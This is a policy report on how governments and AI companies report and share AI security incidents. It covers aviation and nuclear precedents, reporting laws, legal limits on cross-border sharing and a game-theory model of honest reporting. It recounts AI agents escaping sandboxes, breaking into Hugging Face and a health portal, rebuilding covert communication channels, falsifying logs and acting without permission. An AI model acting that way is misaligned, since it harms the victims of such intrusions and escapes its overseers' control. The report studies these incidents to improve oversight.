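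The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, established an international system for exchanging incident reports in 1978, and the IAEA opened it to all IAEA members with nuclear power programmes in 1983. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) lists 35 participating countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan. Participation is voluntary. Each country appoints a coordinator, who reports events that seem to be of international interest.

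If the information is urgent, the coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month. A main report follows, describing the event, its causes, the corrective actions and the lessons. Even the preliminary report is too slow to be an early warning, so the system deals almost entirely in lesson reports. Only users with a professional need get a password, and the public has no access. The NEA and IAEA argue that this restriction makes participants more open with each other. The coordinators meet every year to choose events for closer study, which should help them notice patterns across events.

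The nuclear system receives far fewer reports than the aviation one. Countries have submitted more than 4,300 since it began and now add about 80 a year, a little over two per country. NASA receives five times that yearly total on an average working day, because it takes raw accounts from anyone and sorts them afterwards, while the nuclear coordinators send only events that someone has already investigated. The nuclear method saves foreign readers a lot of work, but an event that one country considers trivial never reaches a second country that might have recognised it.

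As with aviation, there is no good estimate of how many accidents the nuclear reporting system has prevented. The NEA and IAEA credit it with "numerous improvements" to equipment, procedures and training but do not count them. Annual reports fell from 231 in 1985 to 77 in 2018, but the agencies warn against using the number of reports to measure safety.

The system's main weakness is that similar events recur after countries have reported them. Among the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, reviewers found events similar to ones submitted in earlier years. The agencies concluded that corrective actions "were not always effectively implemented". In 2003, the NEA had already devoted a whole paper to recurring events, No. 3 in its *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers*. The problem has persisted even though the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges its members to act on the lessons of operating experience.

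A repeat is weaker evidence against sharing than it seems, because the second plant may never have read the first plant's report, or the two events may have looked alike but had different causes. The database also leaves out plants that read a report, made a repair and avoided an accident. The repeats therefore show that some lessons were lost, but not what share. Some lessons may also be hard to apply. About 62% of the reports from those three years involved human performance, such as staff who did not follow a procedure. A coordinator can send that lesson to 34 other countries in an afternoon, but getting maintenance crews to change their habits takes years.

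### What carries over to AI

Lessons about AI go out of date sooner than lessons in either of these fields. In 2020, the NEA and IAEA published their review of events from 2015 to 2017. That delay is tolerable for reactors that run for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months. A report on one model's peculiar behaviour could arrive after everyone had stopped using that model.

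Causes are also harder to establish. An engineer can examine a cracked valve as often as necessary, but an AI system may behave differently when investigators recreate the same conditions. Participants in a NIST workshop in May named this as an obstacle to investigating incidents, ExecutiveGov reports. Confidentiality on NASA's model, which means removing names and destroying the original report, could make the problem worse. That works for a pilot's account of a confusing runway sign, but an AI investigation depends on detailed records of what the agent did, and those records can easily identify the company.

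Even a correct remedy may not work well for another developer. OpenAI suspects that the agent behind the email scripts misbehaved because of earlier training meant to help models resist prompt injection. If so, a developer that copied the training might have copied this side effect too. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* describes a different kind of failed remedy in its account of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI cleaned its systems and removed the channels its agents had been using to communicate, but the agents built new ones because training had reinforced the behaviour.

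In other respects, AI has advantages. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so few need to be warned, and some of them share suppliers. The fault in Irregular's test environment was like a defective part fitted to several airlines' aircraft, in that one notice could reach everyone concerned.

The number of events need not make sharing unworkable either. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused harm. NASA's analysts handle about 100,000 reports a year. However, someone has to pay for the sorting, and a government that forwarded every case to its allies would repeat the FAA's difficulty on a larger scale.

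Experience in aviation and nuclear power suggests that follow-up deserves as much effort as reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and pilot safe harbours for companies that report candidly. It also recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix a failure and having someone check whether they fixed it. The FAA and some nuclear operators fell short on this follow-up. It is also the easiest of the proposals to leave out of an international agreement, because few governments want foreigners inspecting their repairs.

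### Which lessons travel

How useful a foreign report can be depends partly on what went wrong in 2026. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks the recent cases were mainly engineering failures. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls them "totally preventable". He says the agents did what developers had asked of them, and the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He adds that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity.

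If LeCun is right, the lessons should apply across models and countries. A weakness in a sandbox matters whichever model is inside it, so the advice stays useful when the model changes, and a Chinese or French developer can apply it without learning how an American model works. Much of the advice would also be familiar to any security engineer, so a report would be useful mainly for getting people to check their own systems, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement in July.

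LeCun blames bad sandboxes, which is a good reason to want a common standard for them. His diagnosis therefore arguably supports international cooperation more than his own position suggests. On 13 October about 400 scientists, including his fellow laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant incidents. The broadcaster CNA reports that LeCun did not sign.

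Bengio sees the models themselves as a larger part of the cause. After the Hugging Face break-in, he pointed out that controlled tests had for months shown AI agents cheating and deceiving, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that such behaviour is evidence of the quality of the developer's testing and safeguards, not of a will in the software. If training is part of the cause, developers also need to exchange lessons about training. Those lessons will be harder to transfer between companies, which train their models differently, guard their methods and, as with the email scripts, cannot always explain the results themselves.

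Governments can act on the break-ins that began in test environments without settling this argument. A well-built sandbox contains an agent regardless of its training, so containment lessons are worth sending first even if Bengio is right about the cause. The Medicare breach fits LeCun's account less well. That agent was researching public spending, which required the web, so a sealed sandbox would have prevented the task along with the breach. Developers would have to restrict what an agent may do on the sites it visits, and the way to enforce those limits may vary by model. The lesson for the portal's owner is much simpler. The owner needs to find and close the weakness, since the next intruder may be a different company's agent or a human thief. Any government with a similar portal could have used the same lesson.

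## Which reports reach a government, and may it pass them on?

A government can warn others about a weakness like the one in Australia's Medicare portal only if someone reports it and the law lets the government pass the information on. In 2026, most reporting laws covered serious harm, which few of that year's incidents caused, and agencies that did receive reports faced limits on what they could tell a foreign government.

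### Who has to report what

| Rule | What it covers | Who receives the report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | The same incidents | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
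| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | A state office | 72 hours | As in California |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Incidents that damage networks or data, above a set severity | Sector regulators and police, or the local cyberspace office | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | No |
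| US key practices | Control incidents (voluntary) | NIST and the NSA | None | Yes (voluntary) |
| White House accord | No reporting duty | — | — | — |
| US process under Emil Michael | Undecided | Federal officials | Undecided | Undecided |

The AI Act's reporting deadline is vague, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets exact ones. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

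California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm (the law reserves "catastrophic" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage);
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
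- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. From the start of 2027, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. But Fischer and Presta point out that both laws use essentially the same definition as California and that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The shorter deadline will not apply to breakouts that fall outside that definition.

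A deadline also doesn't shorten the time a developer takes to notice what its agent has done, because the clock starts only at discovery. A 72-hour rule that covered the Medicare breach would have cut OpenAI's wait after discovery from 29 days to three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI may have taken to notice the breach.

China has the shortest deadlines. Under Cyberspace Administration of China measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident that is "relatively major" or worse within one hour, and most other network operators within four. The duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network, so a Chinese developer whose agent broke into a company abroad would have no clear duty under these measures to tell anyone. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin write in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that China has no central body for AI safety.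 At least four ministries and agencies share the oversight, and some lack the technical capacity to assess a frontier model.

One advantage of victims' reports is that a victim can file one before anybody knows who is responsible. Hugging Face went to law enforcement at least four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were the intruders. In 2022, the US Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on themselves. By early 2026, the final rule that would put it into effect had been delayed until May, according to Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. But victims miss a great deal, as most of those in 2026 did, so a government that relies on them alone will hear mainly about intruders who were noisy or careless.

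### The American process

No US federal law clearly requires AI developers to report control incidents. The ten practices of October 2026 do not add such a requirement, but they include a reminder of any existing obligation to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST's AI centre and the NSA invite voluntary reports. The centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Lee and Hedlin. If many developers sent reports, the centre might struggle to read them.

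The White House accord, which six AI companies signed on 29 September, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems. Lee and Hedlin write that it does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no reporting deadline. On 3 December, officials met the signatories to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal safety team and an external auditor as due by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls and a first board committee meeting as due by 31 January 2027. None of the listed dates concerns incident reports.

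At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force put its vice-chair, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for AI laboratories to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. Michael is also the Pentagon's research chief. The task force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If the task force's 120-day deadline runs from its creation on 4 October, its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027.

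CNA reports that on 12 November Michael told colleagues about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. But at the end of that month, Fischer and Presta wrote that companies decide how, when and what to report. The task force is not a regulator, so a mandatory system would need either a new law or an agency that could stretch its existing powers to cover AI developers.

### Testing the rules on Hugging Face

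California did not require a report of the break-in at Hugging Face, the year's best-known AI security incident. State officials said it fell below the threshold, according to GovAI. Nobody was killed or injured, and no known loss approached $1 billion. The deception clause may have come closest to applying, since the agents got around OpenAI's limits several times, but it also requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois probably wouldn't require a report of a similar event in 2027 either.

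OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in, even though the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably did not cover it. It probably did so because the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include cyberattacks. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office then judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Depending on how the AI Office treats OpenAI, other developers who are unsure whether they must report an incident could conclude either that reporting brings trouble or that a thin report brings more trouble than a full one.

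The earlier warning signs matter more for prevention. OpenAI's alarms of 27 June and 5 July came before the break-in, and a report about either might have led someone to ask why the tests were continuing. The events that triggered the alarms did no known harm outside the company, so none of the binding rules in the table clearly covered them. Only the American practices clearly cover such events, and those are voluntary and appeared three months later.

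### How far a wider duty should go

Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI (September 2026) makes seven recommendations to close such gaps. He would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use, where most of the 2026 break-ins began. He would also require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer and specify which data developers must keep. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, and Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because it had kept its test records.

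Kara also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU law does not require such investigations, and the outside inquiries into Hugging Face were voluntary and limited in scope. The other two recommendations are safe harbours and follow-up on repairs, including making sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

A bill in Congress, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would meet part of the demand for independent investigation. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* explains that the board could not regulate anyone and that its findings would not expose anyone to civil or criminal liability. Air accident investigators work in a similar way. But the board would need a majority vote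 to open each case, so it would look at a few large incidents and leave near misses to others. A similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, investigated a major breach of Microsoft's email service before the government dissolved the board in early 2025.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its presentation to a NIST workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warned against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. This is a fair objection to demanding a full lesson report in 72 hours, but a poor reason to delay an early warning, as OpenAI's extra month of analysis in the Medicare case showed. The EU's code largely addresses the objection by calling for a brief first report and a complete one later.

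The Forum also warned governments against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. If telling another developer about a weakness started a legal deadline for the recipient, lawyers at both companies would advise against exchanging such messages. Governments could avoid this fairly easily by specifying in law that a tip from outside does not count as discovery until the developer has had time to check it. The Forum's last warning was that a duty to report does not give anyone the ability to respond, and Services Australia's rarely checked inbox is an example.

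The volume of reports is a harder problem. Laboratories deliberately push agents towards their limits, so a duty to report every "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a control incident could overwhelm an agency with routine test results. Some opposition is also political. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president, when launching the accord, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A narrower duty might satisfy some of these critics. Developers could report at once whenever an agent acts on an outsider's system without permission, and report other near misses in a batch every few months. This would have covered almost every case from 2026 that became public, and spared officials most reports of failed attempts inside a sandbox.

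### What companies tell each other

Companies can also share information about incidents without a law requiring it. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, tell affected organisations promptly and analyse causes together without assigning blame. No single vendor could control the findings, and SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and advice for anyone to use.

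SAFE's supporters argue that the existing system for reporting software flaws does not suit AI agents. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that when a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no flaw to assign a number to and no patch to issue. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. This is a good argument for a new kind of report, but SAFE was still a proposal, and others were invited to help write its rules. A promise of confidentiality also does not by itself protect a member from a court order.

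Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum share information under an agreement they signed in 2025. It covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and "capabilities of concern" such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks. The agreement therefore includes capability findings, which the reporting laws mostly don't cover. Control incidents fit its categories less clearly. For example, an agent that files a real visa form without permission may not have revealed a vulnerability or a dangerous capability, and nobody has threatened the model.

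Neither route is designed to supply governments with incident reports. The Forum says it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and a membership list is a poor guide to which countries face a risk. SAFE's published advice could help a foreign ministry, but the ministry would receive it after the analysis, at the same time as everyone else. An early warning would still have to come from the developer, the victim or another government.

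### What an agency may tell a foreign government

Several bodies of law determine what a government can do with a report it receives. Most leave a way to share the report, but the sender often has to plan for this.

A lesson report may reveal trade secrets about a developer's training methods, internal tools and defences. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose them without legal authority. An agency can avoid this problem by getting the developer's consent or leaving the secrets out.

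The EU's AI Act has an explicit rule for sharing information with foreign regulators. Article 55 places information from developers, including trade secrets, under the confidentiality duties in Article 78, which require the Commission and national authorities to protect business secrets, source code, security interests and legal proceedings. Article 78 also allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that gives adequate protection. If no arrangement exists when an incident occurs, officials have to negotiate one during the emergency or remove the confidential information before sharing.

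California's law is more restrictive. State officials may pass critical safety incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law does not list foreign governments, so a report filed in California would normally reach the Japanese or British government through the US federal government.

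Police and regulators restrict information about active investigations because releasing it could alert a suspect, prejudice a trial or expose a witness. US law keeps grand jury material secret, with limited exceptions that include some sharing with foreign officials. A company that reports an incident to law enforcement can still share its own account of it, but an agency that learned a fact only through the investigation may need permission to pass it on.

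Such cases are likely to become more common. On 5 November the US Department of Justice announced a task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The department's offices should, when asked, notify the task force before opening an investigation, seeking charges or settling a case, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This gives foreign governments and other US agencies a single office to ask about a case, which could speed up permission. It also shows companies more clearly who might prosecute them.

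*Fear of liability* reduces the information an agency has available to share, though it does not stop the agency from sharing. Criminal liability may be the smaller worry for now. Fischer and Presta note that the main US anti-hacking law requires proof that someone accessed a computer intentionally, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself. Civil lawsuits and regulators may be the larger worry. Clayton has said of products that hack websites, "you are responsible".

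The administration has tried both threats and incentives. In October the task force warned companies of unspecified consequences if they failed to report. At the meeting of 12 November its officials recommended that agencies limit legal liability for security incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg story that cites an unnamed official, adds that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sits on the task force. Weeks earlier, his agency had begun preparing possible legal action against AI companies over product safety, so a company's lawyer could reasonably hesitate to send the task force a candid account of an incident.

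Even a generous American safe harbour would not bind a regulator or court in another country. A developer may be willing to report an incident to NIST but refuse to let NIST forward the report to a government that could fine the developer. For safe harbours to help with sharing across borders, the receiving government has to promise similar protection.

Records of an agent's actions can contain personal data, such as names, email addresses, and medical or voting details. In the EU, even an IP address can count as personal data. EU law allows transfers to countries with adequate protection and, in limited circumstances, for important reasons of public interest. In the United States, the Privacy Act restricts what federal agencies may disclose from files about individuals. Officials can usually avoid the issue by deleting the personal details, since a ministry that wants to fix a similar portal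 does not need to know whose records an agent saw. However, deleting them takes time, and agents can produce enormous logs.

*Export controls.* American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. The rules on intrusion software exempt information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and export rules generally do not cover published information. An ordinary warning should therefore be allowed. A long account of how a developer trained or safeguarded a model is less certain to qualify, and whether it does may depend on the destination, because the rules are much stricter for China than for Japan.

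*Classification.* A developer's report is normally unclassified when it arrives, but it can become part of a classified document once an intelligence agency adds what it knows, for example that a foreign spy service is using the same weakness. To share that document with another country, American officials need both the authority to release it to that country and the approval of the agency that supplied the intelligence. Nuclear weapons are an exception because US law can treat design information as secret from the moment someone writes it down, even in a private laboratory. A capability finding about nuclear weapons could therefore be impossible to share from the start.

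To share a report, intelligence agencies often write a separate version that omits the source. A portal's owner needs to know which weakness to repair, but not how the NSA learned that someone was exploiting it. If agencies write this version first, they can send it while they are still arguing about the rest.

*Originator control* applies in addition to all these laws. It is usually based more on agreements and habit than on statute, and an agency that breaks it stops receiving information. The rule works well when a report has one owner. A report on an AI incident often has several, because the developer, the victim, a testing firm and an intelligence agency may each have contributed a part, and each can refuse permission to pass it on.

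### The Act that was due to lapse

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main American protection for companies that share cyber information, was about to expire as these arrangements took shape. The Act shields companies from some lawsuits and competition claims when they share signs of an attack with each other or the government. It also protects them when they monitor their networks in ways that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The government may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, and a company does not give up legal privilege by sharing it.

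As of 4 December 2026, there was no sign that Congress had renewed the Act beyond 11 December. The Act first expired on 30 September 2025 and lapsed for about six weeks before Congress revived it with a series of short extensions. The House's annual defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add definitions of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

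On 3 December the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, started the procedure for a large bill that could include both government funding and the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that negotiators had not released a text. Disagreement over funding for the war with Iran was holding up the talks. *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (The Ritz Herald, 2026) describes a fallback that would fund the government into late March. Earlier stopgap bills included short extensions of the 2015 Act, so another extension seemed possible, but neither article mentions one.

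If the Act lapsed, information that companies had already shared would stay protected, but lawyers would become more cautious about new reports when agencies were asking for more of them. Renewal would still leave a gap, because the Act protects only information about cyber threats and defences. Information about an agent's break-in probably qualifies. National Law Review lists unauthorised payments and unauthorised messages to outsiders among the examples of control incidents in the American practices, and many of these, such as Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police, would be hard to describe as cyber threats.

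### One report from California to Tokyo

The case of the California developer whose agent entered a company's servers through a flaw in widely used software shows how these limits combine. Suppose the developer wants to help, the FBI has opened a case, and the NSA knows of a foreign group using the same flaw.

1. *The developer reports to NIST and the NSA.* Its own management has to agree. If the report names the victim or draws on a testing firm's records, contracts may require their consent as well.
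2. *The American agencies prepare a warning for Japan.* Prosecutors confirm that it will not damage their case. The NSA approves the release of anything based on its intelligence. The developer agrees to the disclosure of any trade secrets.
3. *A Japanese ministry receives the warning.* It may read and use the warning itself, but under originator control it needs American consent to tell anyone else.
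4. *The ministry asks to warn Japanese firms that run the software.* The US agency agrees, possibly after going back to the developer.

That makes at least six approvals: the developer's decision to report, the consent of the victim or testing firm, clearance from prosecutors and from the NSA, the developer's second consent, and the American agency's permission to warn firms. If each took two working days, as a hypothetical figure, and they happened one after another, the firms would hear after 12 working days even if everyone was willing.

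Most of this delay is avoidable. The developer could leave the victim's name out of its first report and state which parts any government may pass to companies at risk. The US agency could leave out the intelligence and give permission for onward warnings in the same message. Only the developer and the prosecutors would then need to give approval, and the warning could arrive in four working days. An early warning limited to which software to repair should take even less time.

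The developer could also write to Tokyo directly, as OpenAI wrote to Australia. It owns most of the information and, subject to export rules and its contracts, can send it without an American agency's consent. But developers usually write to the owners of systems that their agents have entered. They have much less reason to contact a ministry that runs the same software but whose systems the agent never entered, so the ministry depends on another government's willingness to tell it.

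## Why do governments distrust each other with incident reports?

Governments can usually find a lawful way to warn each other about AI security incidents, so legal limits only partly explain why they stay silent. Officials also fear that a report will harm their own country, and they doubt what other countries tell them. These problems are separate, because a government could believe every report it receives from Japan and still refuse to send Japan one.

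### What the sender fears

An incident report can reveal a weakness. For example, an account of how an agent entered a health portal shows that the portal was open and that similar ones may still be. The receiving government might use that knowledge for spying or let it leak, as has happened with software flaws.

Other countries may also blame or punish the government that shares a report. Nearly all the agents that strayed in 2026 ran on American companies' models, so a frank report from the US government could give foreign regulators a case against an American firm.

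A report of what an AI agent did during an incident also reveals some of the agent's capabilities. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. One of them needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI chose to publish this result, but a government whose own laboratory had built such a model might not want to share an incident report that could show rivals how far it had advanced.

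Finally, governments fear exposing their intelligence sources. A government sometimes knows about an incident only because it is spying on the people involved, and a precise warning would let them work out how. Officials therefore cut details even from reports to allies.

### What the receiver fears

A government that receives an incident report worries that it is false, late or selective. A false report could send investigators after the wrong culprit, persuade a government to switch off a healthy system, or disguise espionage as an accident. A report can also be false even if nobody in the sending government lied. VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, relays a Reuters account that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A ministry could pass on such logs in good faith, unaware that an agent had fabricated them.

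A late report can be useless even if it is accurate, because the damage has already happened. The delay also makes the receiver wonder what the sender was doing in the meantime, as Australian parliamentarians did with OpenAI.

Selective reporting is the hardest of these problems to detect, because the receiving government sees only the reports its partner chooses to send. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a partner country had a serious incident in the past three months. If the partner reports nine in ten such incidents, receiving no report for that period should lower the official's estimate to about 9%. If the partner reports only three in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 41%.

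The two sets of fears also make each other worse. A sender protects itself by removing the victim's name, the method and the source of its knowledge, but the resulting report looks much like one that someone has made up or trimmed to mislead.

### When honest reporting pays

A simple model from game theory, a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, helps to show when these fears win. Two governments take part in a long exchange. In each round, each of them has one incident and decides whether to report it. The model has four quantities:

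- *c* is what a report costs its sender, including all the fears above;
- *b* is what the report is worth to the other side, and it is larger than *c*, so both governments do better if both report than if neither does;
- *q* is the probability that the other side discovers an incident its partner has hidden, in which case the exchange ends for good;
- *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one.

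A government that hides an incident saves *c* and still receives its partner's report in that round. What it risks is the future. As long as both governments report, each gains *b* − *c* per round, and all the rounds still to come are worth δ(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) today. Hiding loses that amount with probability *q*. Honest reporting therefore holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving, which gives

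q ≥ c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c))

The table uses invented numbers, with *b* = 3 and δ = 0.9, to show how strongly the answer depends on how much a government loses by reporting an incident. The last column assumes a milder punishment, in which the partner suspends the exchange for five rounds and then resumes it.

| Cost of a report (c) | Discovery rate needed if the exchange ends for good | Discovery rate needed if it stops for five rounds |
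|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 2 | 22% | 54% |
| 2.5 | 56% | No rate is high enough |
| 2.8 | No rate is high enough | No rate is high enough |

Raising the cost of reporting from 1 to 2.5 makes the necessary discovery rate ten times as high. A higher cost gives a government more reason to hide an incident and reduces the net benefit it would lose from the exchange if caught. Once *c* exceeds δ*b*, which is 2.7 here, a government would hide the incident even if it were certain to be caught.

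A discovery rate of 6% seems achievable for AI incidents, since journalists, victims and intelligence agencies all find some of them. A rate of 56% seems far less likely, given how much the victims of 2026 missed. Governments that want honest reports may therefore achieve more by making reports less damaging to the sender than by getting better at catching those who hide incidents. They could leave out sensitive detail or promise not to punish the sender.

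Combining reports that do little harm to the reporting government with more harmful ones in the same exchange also helps. If a government loses 1 unit by reporting each of half its incidents and 2.5 units by reporting each of the others, the discovery rate needed for honesty about the more harmful ones falls from 56% to 22%, because a government caught hiding one would also lose the benefits of exchanging the less harmful reports. An agreement limited to the gravest incidents would lack this advantage.

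Among other simplifications, the model assumes that governments know about their own incidents, and in 2026 they often did not. A government that discovers an unreported incident may not be able to tell whether its partner hid it or never knew about it. Suppose two honest governments are each unaware of a fifth of their own incidents, and each discovers a quarter of those its partner missed. If every discovery ended the exchange, it would last about ten rounds on average. Governments therefore need some way to ask about an unreported incident before they retaliate.

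The model also leaves out false reports, since a government in it can only tell the truth or stay silent. It omits the companies that hold most of the information, and the officials and scientists who may report because they think it is right. It also treats the two governments as equals, with as much to gain and lose as each other and the same power to withdraw, although real cases show that differences between governments matter a lot.

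### Evidence from disease outbreaks

On 25 November 2021 South African scientists announced a new variant of the coronavirus, which the World Health Organization (WHO) named Omicron the next day. Within days, dozens of countries barred travellers from southern Africa, although the WHO advised against blanket bans. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for its skill at detecting variants. The bans fell on the countries nearest to the first report, but the variant had reached Europe before the announcement. Dutch health officials later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November.

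In the model's terms, other governments raised *c* after South Africa had already reported the variant. Yet hiding it would have gained South Africa little, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong were finding it at about the same time, so the discovery rate was close to 100%. South African scientists kept reporting after the bans, probably as much out of scientific habit as calculation, and in 2022 they identified two more Omicron lineages, BA.4 and BA.5.

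AI incidents lack the first of these protections. Laboratories everywhere can sequence a virus that is spreading, but an agent's visit to a foreign server may leave traces that only its developer can interpret. If a government reported an incident and others responded by banning its companies' agents, it would have more reason to hide the next incident than South Africa had. Some restrictions are sensible, since a country that learns of a dangerous agent should be able to block it. But treating a country that comes forward no better than one that gets caught discourages reporting.

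Indonesia, by contrast, withheld virus samples openly, in order to bargain. In early 2007 it announced that it was no longer sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories, although the disease had hit it harder than almost any other country. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia's health minister objected that her country supplied the virus but would struggle to afford the vaccine. The dispute led in 2011 to a WHO framework under which vaccine makers that use the shared samples contribute money, vaccines or other benefits in return.

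Indonesia complained that it gave up more than it gained from the exchange, and an exchange like that is not worth keeping at any discovery rate. Sharing reports on AI incidents could produce the same imbalance, except that the richest country would be the one giving up more than it gained. Since most frontier developers are American, the United States would send most of the reports about agents that stray, while countries without such developers would mainly receive them. In return, those countries could report American agents that the developers have missed, which their victims, ministries and security firms may notice. Asking them for this information as part of the agreement would give Washington a better reason to take part.

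In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials denied the leak and blamed contaminated meat. An honest report would have revealed a biological weapons programme banned by the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had joined, so nothing other countries could have offered in return would have come close to making up for the damage.

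American intelligence suspected the truth within a year, but when Soviet doctors presented the false meat story to scientists in the United States in 1988, some found it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow band downwind of the facility.

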